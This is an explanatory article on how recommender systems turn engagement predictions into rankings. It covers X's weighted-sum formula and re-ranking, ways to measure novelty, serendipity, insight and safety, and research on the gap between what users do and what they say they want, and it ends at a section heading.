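# Specifying objectives for recommender systems: reconciling several user goals with one engagement or relevance score

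## How a recommender turns predictions into a ranking

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each user from a collection too large to look through. Recommenders choose the videos on YouTube's home page, the posts in Facebook and X feeds, the films Netflix suggests and the related products on Amazon. Nearly all of them give each item a score and sort by it. The score is usually a prediction of engagement, which means any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, replying or spending time watching. Some companies describe the score as predicted relevance, a model's estimate of how well an item matches a user's interests. The two are much the same, because the model usually learns those interests from past engagement.

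A person opening a feed in the evening may want to find something new, understand a subject a little better, and avoid seeing anything horrible before bed. A system that sorts by one number can serve these wishes only as far as that number reflects them. A recommender's objective is the quantity engineers build it to maximise. A proxy is a measurable quantity they optimise in place of what people care about. Almost every objective in use is a proxy, because a server can record clicks but not whether someone's evening was well spent.

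### From a large collection to a short list

The process is easiest to see at X (formerly Twitter), because the company publishes code for its For You feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the first release to 20 January 2026. In May, X added a small trained model that outsiders could run. On 13 August, it released the weights that set how much each action counts, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), a report on a Russian security site whose title means that copying a link is worth 40 times a like.

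The system starts by gathering candidates. X (2026) describes two main sources in the documentation to its code. One holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. The other searches everyone else's posts with two neural networks. One network turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each post, and the system keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's, as measured by the dot product. This comparison is crude, but running a company's best model on every post for every visitor would take too much computation. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from a blocked or muted account.

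According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code by a blogger who read it with AI help, the system gathers a few thousand candidates for each request, keeps 50 after scoring, and shows 35. A better scoring formula can't help a post that the lightweight candidate search misses, because that post is never scored.

A larger model, a transformer of the kind that underlies chatbots, then uses the user's engagement history to estimate how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions on each candidate post. The May documentation lists fifteen actions, four of them negative: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. By August the list had grown to about sixty predictions, some of them amounts rather than probabilities, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking.

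X built this model so that candidate posts cannot influence one another's predictions. A post gets the same score whatever else is in the batch, so the system can store scores and reuse them for a few minutes. But the score does not reflect whether four other posts about the same quarrel are already in the feed, so a later step has to handle the repetition.

### The weighted sum

The system now has dozens of predictions for each post and needs one number to sort by. X's answer, and the usual one in the industry, is to multiply each prediction by a weight and add up the results:

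score(user, item) = Σ weight(action) × P(action | user, item)

Here P(action | user, item) is the predicted probability that the user takes that action on seeing the item, and Σ means a sum over all the actions, which gives the ranking score. If the weights give a reply 5 points and a like half a point, the score is the expected number of points the item will earn from that user. Only the ratios between the weights affect the order, so doubling every weight doubles every score but leaves the ranking unchanged.

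Twitter's 2023 formula had the same structure, as Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The final sum has hardly changed since then, although the systems that make the predictions have changed a great deal.

This table uses the August 2026 weights, which *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) copied from the code. The probabilities are invented for one imaginary viewer and post, and the table leaves out several smaller terms.

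| Action | Weight | Probability (invented) | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.0400 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.0500 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 0.001 | 0.0040 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.0432 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | 0.0001 | −0.0031 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | 0.0001 | −0.0059 |
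| Report the post | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 |
| **Total** | | | **0.0784** |

The weights run from half a point to 234, yet most of the contributions are of similar size, because the actions with huge weights are rare. Many people missed this in August. They divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. It doesn't. The weights multiply a forecast about one viewer, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found no term in the formula that subtracts a fixed amount for each report a post has received. (Reports may well have effects elsewhere, in moderation or in training the model.)

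According to a comment in the source code, which both walk-throughs mention, each weight reflects both how much X values the action and how often it happens. The weights are therefore a poor guide to the company's values. Copying a link may carry 20 points because X prizes private sharing, or because so few people copy links that a smaller weight would have no visible effect on the total. A reader would need to know how often each action occurs to tell which. Few people would write down the order of the penalties unprompted, since a predicted block lowers the score less than a predicted "not interested".

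X's documentation also states that the company has eliminated every hand-engineered feature from the system. That may be true of the model's inputs, but the objective is still hand-engineered. Although the model learned in training to predict how likely a reply is, a person had to decide that a reply is worth ten likes, and that value is a constant in a configuration file.

People at X keep revising those constants. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model, reports that the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. Over the same months the weight of a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty relative to likes fell slightly, from about 86 likes to about 79.

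The same release labels posts that fish for replies. X says the system no longer counts predicted replies when it ranks a labeled post, which means the reply weight in the formula drops to zero. Mick could not confirm that the change is live, because one switch is missing from the public code. In the comments under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, several readers objected that nobody outside the company can check that the live site runs the published code. They are right, which is a reason for some caution about any single weight. The form of the calculation is more certain, since Twitter's earlier release had it too.

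### After the sum

Sorting items by the weighted sum would be enough to produce a feed, but in practice a further stage, called re-ranking, adjusts the scored items, often based on the list as a whole. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments in X's code.

When a post's predicted negatives outweigh its positives, the recommender rescales its score into a narrow band just above zero, keeping such posts in their original order. It does this because later steps multiply scores by fractions, and multiplying a negative score by 0.75 would raise it. The recommender may then move one post that few people have seen, from an author with a small following, up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to give new material a chance to be seen.

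The next step deals with authors who post a lot. If k posts by the same author already stand higher, the system multiplies a post's score by

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k

so the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and no post falls below a quarter. After that, posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. A stranger's post therefore needs a raw score one third higher than a friend's original post to draw level with it. The last adjustment penalises posts that resemble one another too closely, with a single setting that trades score against variety.

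Visibility rules then remove content such as spam and gore, with stricter limits on posts from strangers than on posts from accounts the user follows. The advertising system may change the order again. The order on the screen can therefore differ a good deal from the order of the weighted sum, so finding out what a feed favours requires looking at both.

### From stars to clicks to watch time

Early recommender researchers tried to predict star ratings rather than engagement. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings ten per cent more accurately than its own system did, and a team won the prize in 2009. Star ratings let people say what they thought of a film, but they had serious drawbacks for a company choosing what to recommend. Most people never leave a rating, and those who do tend to give high ones. YouTube reported in 2009 that the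 great majority of its ratings were five stars, and soon replaced them with a thumb up or down.

Clicks are far more plentiful, since every visit produces some. But a click reflects the viewer's reaction to a title and thumbnail, not to the video itself. Viewers may click on a video and leave ten seconds later, so a system that ranks by clicks rewards the creators who are best at getting people to click on videos they soon abandon.

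In 2012 YouTube changed its recommendations, and then its search, to favour videos that people went on watching. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, recalled in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The company kept the change anyway. The order of videos changed so much because clicks and watch time can produce opposite rankings. Suppose one in ten people shown a video's title click on it and watch for ten seconds, while one in fifty click on another and watch for ten minutes. The first video gets five times as many clicks, but the second has an expected watch time of twelve seconds per person shown the title, compared with one second for the first.

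Watch time is harder to fake than a click, but it still only records what people did. Platforms have since added surveys and begun measuring whether users keep coming back, so that they don't rely on watch time alone.

### Four things a platform might be maximising

Critics often accuse platforms of "maximising engagement", and platforms often deny it. Both can be right, because the phrase can refer to any of four levels.

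Company goals are at the top level. Meta, for example, says that Facebook's goal is to show people posts from "the people, interests, and ideas that you find valuable". Revenue is also a goal at this level, whether or not the company says so. No computer can evaluate whether a given post meets a goal like Meta's for a given reader.

Below that, managers give each team a goal, which is a metric to improve over several months, such as daily users or hours watched. The goal shapes which ideas people try.

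The next level is the launch decision. Engineers test a proposed change on a fraction of users and look at its effect on many measures, then someone decides whether to release it to everyone. A change that raises clicks may be rejected because it also raises complaints. The lowest level is the ranking score, a sum the system computes for each candidate.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts written to make them angry. The formula gave angry replies the same points as any other reply. In the table above, raising the predicted chance of a reply from 0.01 to 0.03 adds 0.10 to the score, and the predicted chance of a "not interested" would have to more than triple to cancel that gain.

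The remedy was a bonus for posts by friends. Bier called it a "15x boost", but the code that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* examined adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. The ranking score could not have revealed the original problem, which people overseeing the system noticed and addressed by changing a constant.

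The levels can also conflict. Suppose a team adds a term for some user goal to the ranking score, but its managers still judge every launch by hours watched. Later changes that reduce the term's influence will tend to look like improvements, and after a year of such launches the term may have little effect on the ranking. It therefore helps to know which level a proposed objective is meant for.

### What people do and what they say

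A ranking score built from predicted actions relies almost entirely on what economists call revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. It makes little use of stated preference, which is what the person says they want when asked. Negative actions are a partial exception, because tapping "not interested" lets a user state a preference, though only in a very limited way.

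There is good reason to use people's behaviour as a signal, because it is plentiful, requires no extra effort from them, and is less likely to give a flattering picture of their tastes. When Netflix dropped star ratings in 2017, one of its reasons was that subscribers would give five stars to a documentary and three to a silly comedy, but keep watching silly comedies. A service that ranked films by those ratings would have filled the screen with ones that people admired but did not watch.

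Behaviour is, however, most reliable as evidence of preference when a person knows the options, considers them and then chooses, and feeds meet these conditions poorly. Users choose only from what the ranking has already shown them, so their behaviour can't reveal a taste for a subject they have never come across. They click before they watch, so a click reflects what they hope a video will be like. People also look at some things, such as a crash beside the road, that few of them would ask to see more of.

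Stated preferences have their own flaws. People answer carelessly or describe the person they would like to be, and most don't answer at all. But suppose someone watches videos of people arguing every night and says each morning that it was a waste of time. That answer may be partly a pose, but an objective based only on what people watch ignores it entirely, which is hard to defend on any view of what preferences are.

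### Five videos

In this invented example, a video service has five candidate videos for one viewer. "Engagement" is the predicted probability that the viewer engages with the video, and "worth the time" is the probability that the viewer later calls it worth the time. Novelty runs from 0 (entirely familiar to this viewer) to 1 (entirely new). The last column is the probability that the video causes distress.

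| Video | Engagement | Worth the time | Novelty | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a quarrel | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B, a familiar favourite | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| C, an explainer on a new subject | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| D, an obscure and dull clip | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| E, a gripping accident video | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If the ranking score has a single term, engagement, with a weight of 1, each item's score is its value in the first column. Sorting by score gives A (0.80), E (0.75), B (0.70), C (0.45), D (0.15). Any other positive weight gives the same order.

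On a phone that shows three videos at a time, the viewer sees the quarrel, the accident and the old favourite. The explainer, the video they are most likely to be glad they watched, is off the screen, below these three. The video ranked first is the one they are least likely to say was worth their time. The order would be the same even if the predictions were perfectly accurate.

Sorting by a different column doesn't solve the problem either. Sorting by "worth the time" gives C, B, E, D, A, which looks much better, but E, in third place, has a 30% chance of upsetting the viewer. Sorting by novelty puts the dull clip first.

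## Turning user goals into quantities that can be measured

The table of five videos listed each one's novelty, its chance of being worth the viewer's time and its chance of causing distress. A service can't simply look these numbers up. Someone has to define each term, find something the service can record that should correlate with it, and then check that it does, a step researchers often skip.

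### Novelty

An item is novel to a user who doesn't already know it. A service has no record of most of what people know, because they also hear songs on the radio and watch films at friends' houses. The commonest measure therefore relies on popularity, on the theory that a person probably hasn't come across something that few people have come across. If p(i) is the share of users who have interacted with item i, the item's novelty is its self-information, a term from information theory:

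novelty(i) = −log₂ p(i)

The novelty of an item can be measured as −log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of users who have interacted with it. A film that half the users have watched scores 1 bit, one that 1 in 100 has watched scores 6.6, and one that 1 in 1,000 has watched scores about 10. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, also give a simpler version, 1 − p(i), which is the probability that a randomly chosen user has never interacted with the item. This version hardly separates rare items from very rare ones (0.99 against 0.999). The logarithmic version separates them clearly, but it also gives high scores to films that almost nobody watches because they are bad.

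Either way, an item gets the same score for every user. An obscure jazz recording counts as highly novel even for a collector who owns three copies. The usual fix is to measure distance from the user's own history:

novelty(i, u) = average of d(i, j) over the items j in user u's history

Here d(i, j) measures how different items i and j are, for instance by genre. The collector's recording now scores low, as it should, but so does a record in the same style that came out yesterday. *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) distinguishes novel songs from unusual ones. A song is novel if it is new to the listener, even if it is typical of their taste, and unusual if it differs from what they usually play, even if they already know it. Popularity is a rough guide to whether a song is novel, and distance to whether it is unusual, but a reported "novelty" score may refer to either property.

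### Diversity, unexpectedness and serendipity

Diversity is a property of a list. The standard measure takes every pair of items in a list R of n items, works out how unlike the two are, and averages the results:

diversity(R) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summing over each pair once

Castells and Jannach illustrate the difference between novelty and diversity with a playlist of Enya's "Orinoco Flow" and AC/DC's "Highway to Hell". Almost everyone has heard both songs, so neither is novel, but the pair is very diverse. Two rare recordings that sound alike would be novel but not diverse.

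Unexpectedness compares the list with a set E of items that the user would have expected. The simplest version is the share of the list that falls outside E:

unexpectedness(R) = |R \ E| / |R|

If a plain list of bestsellers would have contained seven of the ten items, the unexpectedness score is 0.3. The score depends heavily on the choice of E, which is the bestseller list in this example. In *What Is Serendipity?*, Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) list studies that measured unexpectedness by comparing items with a basic recommender's output, by comparing them with the user's profile, or by low popularity, and others that asked users whether they were surprised.

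Serendipity also requires the surprise to be a good one. A common way to compute it is to count novelty only for items relevant to the user. For the five videos, that means multiplying each one's novelty by its chance of being worth the time. The explainer gets 0.56, the dull clip 0.285, the accident video 0.27, and the quarrel and the old favourite less than 0.03 each. This is a big improvement on novelty alone, which put the dull clip first. It still misses items that are serendipitous without being novel. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, point out that an article someone read long ago can be serendipitous when recent events make it relevant again.

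An early definition quoted in *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) adds the condition that the user might not have found the item otherwise, which none of these formulas tests directly. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) build an economic model around the same idea, in which a recommendation is worth the difference between how well off users are with it and how well off they would be choosing alone. In their simulations, people who consumed more diverse items were not always better off. A platform would need to know what real users believe about items they haven't tried to calculate the difference for them, so Aridor and colleagues recommend collecting data on those beliefs.

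Serendipity formulas apparently don't match what people experience very well. Binst and Smets describe an attempt to compare them with users' answers to a single question, whether the item was a pleasant surprise. The correlations were small and mostly not statistically significant. This may be partly because "pleasant surprise" covers experiences as different as finding a bar for a date and developing an interest in foraging.

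Questionnaires have had problems too. ResQue, the one researchers most often use to measure serendipity, has no question about serendipity and asks about novelty instead, so recommendations that a user found unfamiliar and boring would score well. Binst and Smets tested new questions on 27 people, who browsed services such as TikTok or Spotify and then explained how they understood each question. In the resulting questionnaire, a recommendation counts as broadening someone's taste only if the encounter was fortuitous, the content was unusual for them and it intrigued them. This is stricter than a weighted sum, in which very unusual content can score well even if it doesn't interest the user.

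Serendipity seems worth the effort of measuring. Castells and Jannach cite a large survey of shoppers in which it mattered more to satisfaction than novelty or diversity alone. *RecField* (2026) also cites evidence that novelty and unexpectedness affect satisfaction through perceived serendipity.

### Insight

Insight is what a user learns or understands from an item. The easiest way to measure it is to ask users right after a video, "Was this informative?" Their answers show whether they feel they learned something. A fluent, confident video can produce that feeling even if it is wrong, and viewers who believed a false claim can't report that it misled them.

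Asking users about a video a week after they watch it should filter out videos that only seemed clever at the time. But by then people have forgotten much of what they watched, and those who remember and reply are unlikely to be typical.

A knowledge test measures learning without relying on users' own opinion of it. Suppose 40 per cent of viewers answer a question correctly before the explainer and 70 per cent afterwards, while in a comparison group that never saw it the figure rises from 40 to 45. The explainer's effect is 25 percentage points. But someone has to write questions for every item, which isn't feasible for most of a large catalogue. The test also covers only what its writer thought worth asking, so it would miss a viewer's realisation that they had misunderstood their brother for years.

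Chart recommenders are a good place to study insight, because insight is the only reason to use them. They suggest charts to an analyst exploring a table of data, who wants findings that are not obvious but still bear on the question at hand. For *Deconstructing Categorization in Visualization Recommendation*, Lee, Setlur and colleagues (2021) built a system that ranks charts by statistical signs of interest, such as how strongly two columns correlate or how far a subgroup departs from the overall pattern. These proxies for insight fail predictably, because a very strong pattern is often one that everybody already knows. After the system showed one participant that height correlates with weight, the participant lost interest in all its other correlations.

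To measure insight, Lee and colleagues asked 24 people at a software company to explore a dataset for half an hour while talking aloud, then counted the findings they voiced. The twelve people who saw recommended charts in labelled groups voiced 171 insights, while the twelve who saw recommendations in one shuffled grid without labels voiced 96. One participant looking at the ages of Russian Olympic medallists noticed from the neighbouring charts that Italy had some remarkably old medallists. A click log would have recorded that discovery poorly, because it came from comparing several charts.

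Counting the insights users voice has a serious weakness because it includes wrong ones. In a warm-up task, the system displayed charts for only three of four possible answers, and many participants who relied on it answered without checking the fourth.

"Not obvious" can mean either novel or surprising. *Cube Query Interestingness* (Gkitsakis, Kaloudis and colleagues, 2023), a study of queries to business databases, calls information novel if the user didn't know it and surprising if it contradicts something the user believed. For example, a manager who expects sales of about 100,000 in Athens and finds fewer than 50,000 is surprised. Software can score surprise only if it has some record of what the user believed, which most recommenders lack. In the paper's user study, no single quality dominated, but surprise and relevance seemed to matter most to people's interest. Surprise mattered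 less as the session went on, and novelty gained some importance later, so a recommender that gives these qualities fixed weights would be somewhat wrong for part of every session.

### Safety

For a single item, the natural measure of safety is the probability that it distresses this particular viewer, the last column in the table of five videos. These chances mount up over a list. If the viewer's reactions to different videos are independent, the chance that at least one of the top three by engagement (the quarrel, the accident and the old favourite) upsets them is

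1 − (0.90 × 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 0.38

A service can estimate the individual probabilities from user reports, moderator labels and surveys. All three tend to miss people who are upset but scroll on without saying so.

Distress is also different from harm, since a sad film may disturb someone without harming them. Binst and Smets at first listed "something toxic" among the questions about unpleasant feelings, next to "something disturbing". They moved the "toxic" question to the scale for effects on a person's life because their interviewees took the word to mean a change for the worse.

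Repetition can also cause harm. One video about losing weight does most people no harm, but forty a day for a month might, even though each has a distress score near zero and no moderator would remove it. Adding up the separate scores can't detect this, because the effect of each video depends on the ones before it. The service needs a measure of exposure over time, such as the share of a user's last 500 videos that dealt with one subject. In 2022 a London coroner concluded that online material had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, aged 14, and described algorithms producing "binge periods" of content, some of which she had not requested.

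The same count can mean different things for different people. Watching forty weight-loss videos a day may be research for a nutrition student but a relapse for someone with an eating disorder. An average over all users hides such differences. Suppose a cheerful video about newborn babies distresses 2 viewers in 100, both of them parents who have recently lost a child. The average risk is 2 per cent, but the risk for recently bereaved parents may be closer to 80 per cent. To estimate risk more accurately, the service would have to work out who is bereaved, which many people would not want.

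### Where the goals collide

Maximising any one of these measures produces a bad list. Castells and Jannach note that a list picked at random will usually score very well on both novelty and diversity, though hardly anything in it is relevant to the user. This is because in a catalogue of a million videos, nearly all are obscure and different from one another, and any given viewer would enjoy only a tiny fraction. Moderate amounts of novelty and diversity work better. In one study they cite, readers' satisfaction with lists of books peaked at an intermediate level of variety, and in another, too many unfamiliar films made people less satisfied.

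How much relevance to give up for diversity depends on what the diversity is for, and a formula for the distance between articles cannot settle that. Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe several theories of democracy that give different answers for news. On a liberal view, a feed of cat videos and celebrity gossip is acceptable if it reflects the citizen's own choice, whereas on a deliberative view the feed should confront people with opinions they had not considered.

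Insight and safety also conflict. In their 2025 interviews with 17 people, Binst and colleagues defined serendipity to exclude negative effects. Binst and Smets dropped this rule a year later because disturbing news can still help people protect themselves. An objective that penalised all distress equally would rank a flood warning lower in the feed of someone who lives by the river.

### What young adults want from a news feed

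*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compares what Americans aged 18 to 24 engage with and what they say they want. In an online survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not favor these sources in their engagement. Source quality was rated mainly by NewsGuard, which scores news outlets for reliability.

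Twenty of them were then interviewed, and each built a feed from 15 posts for one of three imaginary users. In explaining their choices, eleven mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy, nine mentioned informative or educational content, seven mentioned relevance, and only five mentioned entertainment. Balance between viewpoints was also among the values they discussed most, and some wanted to keep out inflammatory or very negative posts. Kim and colleagues counted mentions and did not ask anyone to rank the values. The feeds they built had less in common with a feed sorted by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds did.

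The participants' values conflicted here too. One participant hesitated over a post that was accurate but, in their view, spread "negative vitriol" between the parties. Four of the twenty built something close to an engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a company would. The other two wanted trustworthy news but couldn't tell which outlets were reliable, and even a sincere stated preference doesn't help much if people can't recognise what they are asking for.

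The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues screened out the four people who didn't have one. The tasks probably widened the gap, since participants were asked to follow their instincts in one and to reflect in the other. Participants' perceptions of balance were also unreliable. They described the engagement feed as one-sided, but by the study's measure it mixed left and right about as much as the feeds they had built themselves.

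### Whether choices reveal an appetite for variety

Even if people's statements and clicks disagree about news quality, a service might still be able to learn from their choices how much novelty or diversity each person wants. *Looks Can Be Deceiving* (Dokoupil, Peska and Boratto, 2023) tested this with films. Over eight sessions, 106 people compared two lists at a time, one ranked by predicted relevance alone and one that also took novelty and diversity into account. They picked films they would consider watching that night and gave each list up to five stars. After each session, they could move sliders that set how much relevance, novelty and diversity counted in the second list.

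People clearly preferred the relevance list to both versions of the mixed list. They selected 37 per cent of its films, against 19 and 26 per cent for the mixed versions, and gave it 3.2 stars, against 2.3 and 2.7. Within the mixed lists, they picked the more relevant, less novel and less diverse films, even though they had set the weights themselves. Those who asked for the most diversity liked the mixed lists least, but showed no sign of lowering their sliders in response.

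Dokoupil and colleagues conclude that people seemingly overstated how much diversity they wanted. A service that inferred this from their choices would certainly have set it lower. But immediate choices may understate how much variety benefits people later. People who took an above-average share of their early choices from the mixed lists gave later lists higher ratings, 2.9 stars against 2.6, while selecting about as many films. This is only a correlation, over sessions with no time between them, and such people may simply be easier to please.

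The sliders may also not have controlled what people thought they did. The study treated two films as different if their patterns of ratings differed. The mixed lists scored far higher than the relevance list on this measure, but covered almost exactly the same share of genres. Someone who turned up "diversity" to get a wider mix of genres would have got little more than before, and might reasonably have gone back to picking the film they expected to like.

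## Predicting where an engagement objective will fail users

The film study leaves a designer unsure whether to trust a person's slider setting, which asked for more variety, or the same person's choice a little later of the film they expected to like. Most recommenders go by the later choice. Several groups of theorists have tried to work out when that goes wrong. They define a simplified user and a simplified goal for the recommender, then ask what happens to the user as the recommender gets better at reaching that goal. The recommenders in these models fail users for different reasons, so each model suggests different evidence for a designer to look for.

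### Why behaviour deserves some trust

Behavioural data is plentiful, and it is less skewed than people's own answers by their wish to look good. Kim and colleagues asked participants to build feeds for imaginary users to reduce the temptation to give answers that sounded good. Behaviour is also harder to fake, since ticking "more opera" takes far less effort than sitting through three hours of it.

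Even when people state their interests sincerely, they leave a lot out. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendation, compared the interests that 698 readers had listed in their profiles with what they clicked. For 77 per cent of them, the category they clicked most was on the list. But the listed categories and the most-clicked ones overlapped by only 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets). The audit explains this by the way people read, which varied more and depended more on the situation than a list of interests could capture, rather than by a failure of the profiles.

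There is also some evidence that basing recommendations on users' behaviour makes them better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings benefited consumers substantially more than showing everyone the same bestseller ranking, although some gained much more than others. But economists usually calculate such gains from people's choices, so someone who doubts that choices reflect what is good for people could reasonably reject the estimate.

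The critic can still object that people have poor information and a narrow set of options when they choose from a feed. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) adds a lack of self-control to these problems. Some things people care about, such as the tone of public debate, rarely come up as a choice.

### Watching more than one wants to

If a guest at a party eats a whole bowl of crisps, the host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping it would go away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model in which each user has two selves. The reflective self knows what the user wants from a visit. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without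 stopping to think.

Three numbers describe the content. Its value, v, is the average benefit of an item while the user still wants to continue. Its span, q, is the probability after each item that the user wants another. Its moreishness, p, is the probability that an item gets the impulsive self to continue. A fourth number, W, is what the user could have gained by spending the time one item takes on something else.

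A session then has two parts. The user wants to see 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. After that, further items are worth nothing to them, but they can leave only when an item fails to hook them. They sit through another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs them W. Adding the two parts gives

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

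If the benefit would be negative, the user foresees this and stays away, so both quantities are zero. The table shows an invented example with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | Span q | Moreishness p | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.667 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
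| Interesting for longer | 0.857 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

Two of these changes each lengthen the session from five items to seven. One cuts the user's benefit by four-fifths and the other raises it by two-fifths, so session length alone doesn't distinguish them. A team that kept increasing its content's moreishness would see engagement rise with every launch until p passed about 0.71, when the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the highest engagement gives the user zero benefit.

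The platform in this model tries to make its users as well off as possible, but it fails because it treats the time they spend as evidence of how well off they are.

Content that is more moreish isn't always worse for users, since gripping videos are often better videos. If value rises with moreishness, the user's benefit can go up for a while before it falls. In general, Kleinberg and colleagues show that the content with the highest engagement can be worse for users than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item. For example, a ten-part repair tutorial that could have been one short video can hold users' interest for longer and give them less per part without being moreish.

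Engagement is therefore a good objective where nothing is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues put a number on this. If moreishness never exceeds α and value always lies within β of some level v₀, then ranking by engagement costs the user at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the session length under the best content. With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 1.5 and a session of five items, the most the user can lose is about 0.6, nearly all of it because of the differences in value.

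The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, and someone who thinks an evening of silly videos is a perfectly good evening could reject that. It also assumes that users know roughly what a visit will be worth and that their habits don't change. But its main point holds even if many of the details are doubtful, because it requires only that users spend some time on the platform that they would rather have spent elsewhere.

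Designers can look for moreishness in several ways. They can ask a sample of users how satisfied they were after a session and compare the answers with its length. Satisfaction that rises with length and then falls suggests content that is both valuable and hard to leave. They can also ask people how long they had meant to stay. The difference between that and the actual session length, their regret, is an estimate of p/(1 − p). Minimizing regret would be a poor objective, because people who never visit have none. A change that lengthens sessions while fewer people visit is a bad sign, and so is a rise in the number of users who switch on break reminders. If many people leave as soon as a reminder appears, the reflective self was probably ready to go. If turning on autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science, gossip is probably more moreish.

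Showing more thumbnails also raises the chance that at least one will hook the viewer. If each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance with ten is 65 per cent. In the model, maximising engagement tends to put more options on the screen than is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case where the opposite happens.

### Resisting the feed, and recommending only worthy things

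Users can push back by refusing to watch what they would rather not see. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much foresight this takes. There are two kinds of item, a tempting kind that holds everyone for longer and a more rewarding kind that only some users prefer. When the system's experience of other users favours the tempting kind, a person who wants the rewarding kind has to skip tempting items for a while and give up the smaller pleasure they bring. This pays only for someone who looks ahead more than

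r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)) steps

where r(b) is the reward from the better item and r(a) the reward from the tempting one. With rewards of 10 and 8, the user must look five steps ahead, and with rewards of 10 and 9, ten steps. People with shorter horizons give in, and the system carries on as before.

A button that lets people register dislike with a little effort makes this easier. If the tempting item holds people twice as long, the rewards are 10 and 8, and pressing the button subtracts 1 from their reward, the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. This supports buttons like X's "not interested", though Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the system has correctly inferred their strategies. A designer could check whether people who press such a button then get a different feed or have to keep pressing it.

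Ranking by value alone has the same weakness as Netflix's old star ratings. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) points out that what people watch also depends on what else they could be doing. One author rented the nearly four-hour "Lawrence of Arabia" by post, returned it unwatched four months later, and then watched it on a 15-hour flight. In the paper's model, people choose based on a mixture of temptation and enrichment, defined as what they truly want from an item, and they can always do something else instead. The system should maximise the enrichment people get, whether from its items or from whatever they do instead.

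The five videos show the difference. Suppose "worth the time" is the chance that someone who has watched a video gives it a good verdict. Multiplying it by the chance of engagement gives 0.36 for the explainer, 0.35 for the old favourite, 0.34 for the accident, 0.16 for the quarrel and 0.05 for the dull clip. The explainer stays in first place, but only just, because the viewer is much more likely to watch the favourite. This calculation leaves out Anwar and colleagues' point that a tempting video placed beside the explainer draws viewers away from it. It also ignores what the viewer would otherwise be doing, though it may be best to recommend nothing to a student who is putting off revision.

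Anwar and colleagues separate the two qualities by comparing ratings with choices, assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. An item that people rate highly but seldom choose, or choose often but rate poorly, is a sign that the two qualities differ. Anwar and colleagues expect the model to suit YouTube and Netflix better than a social feed, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

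### Rare tastes that count as single clicks

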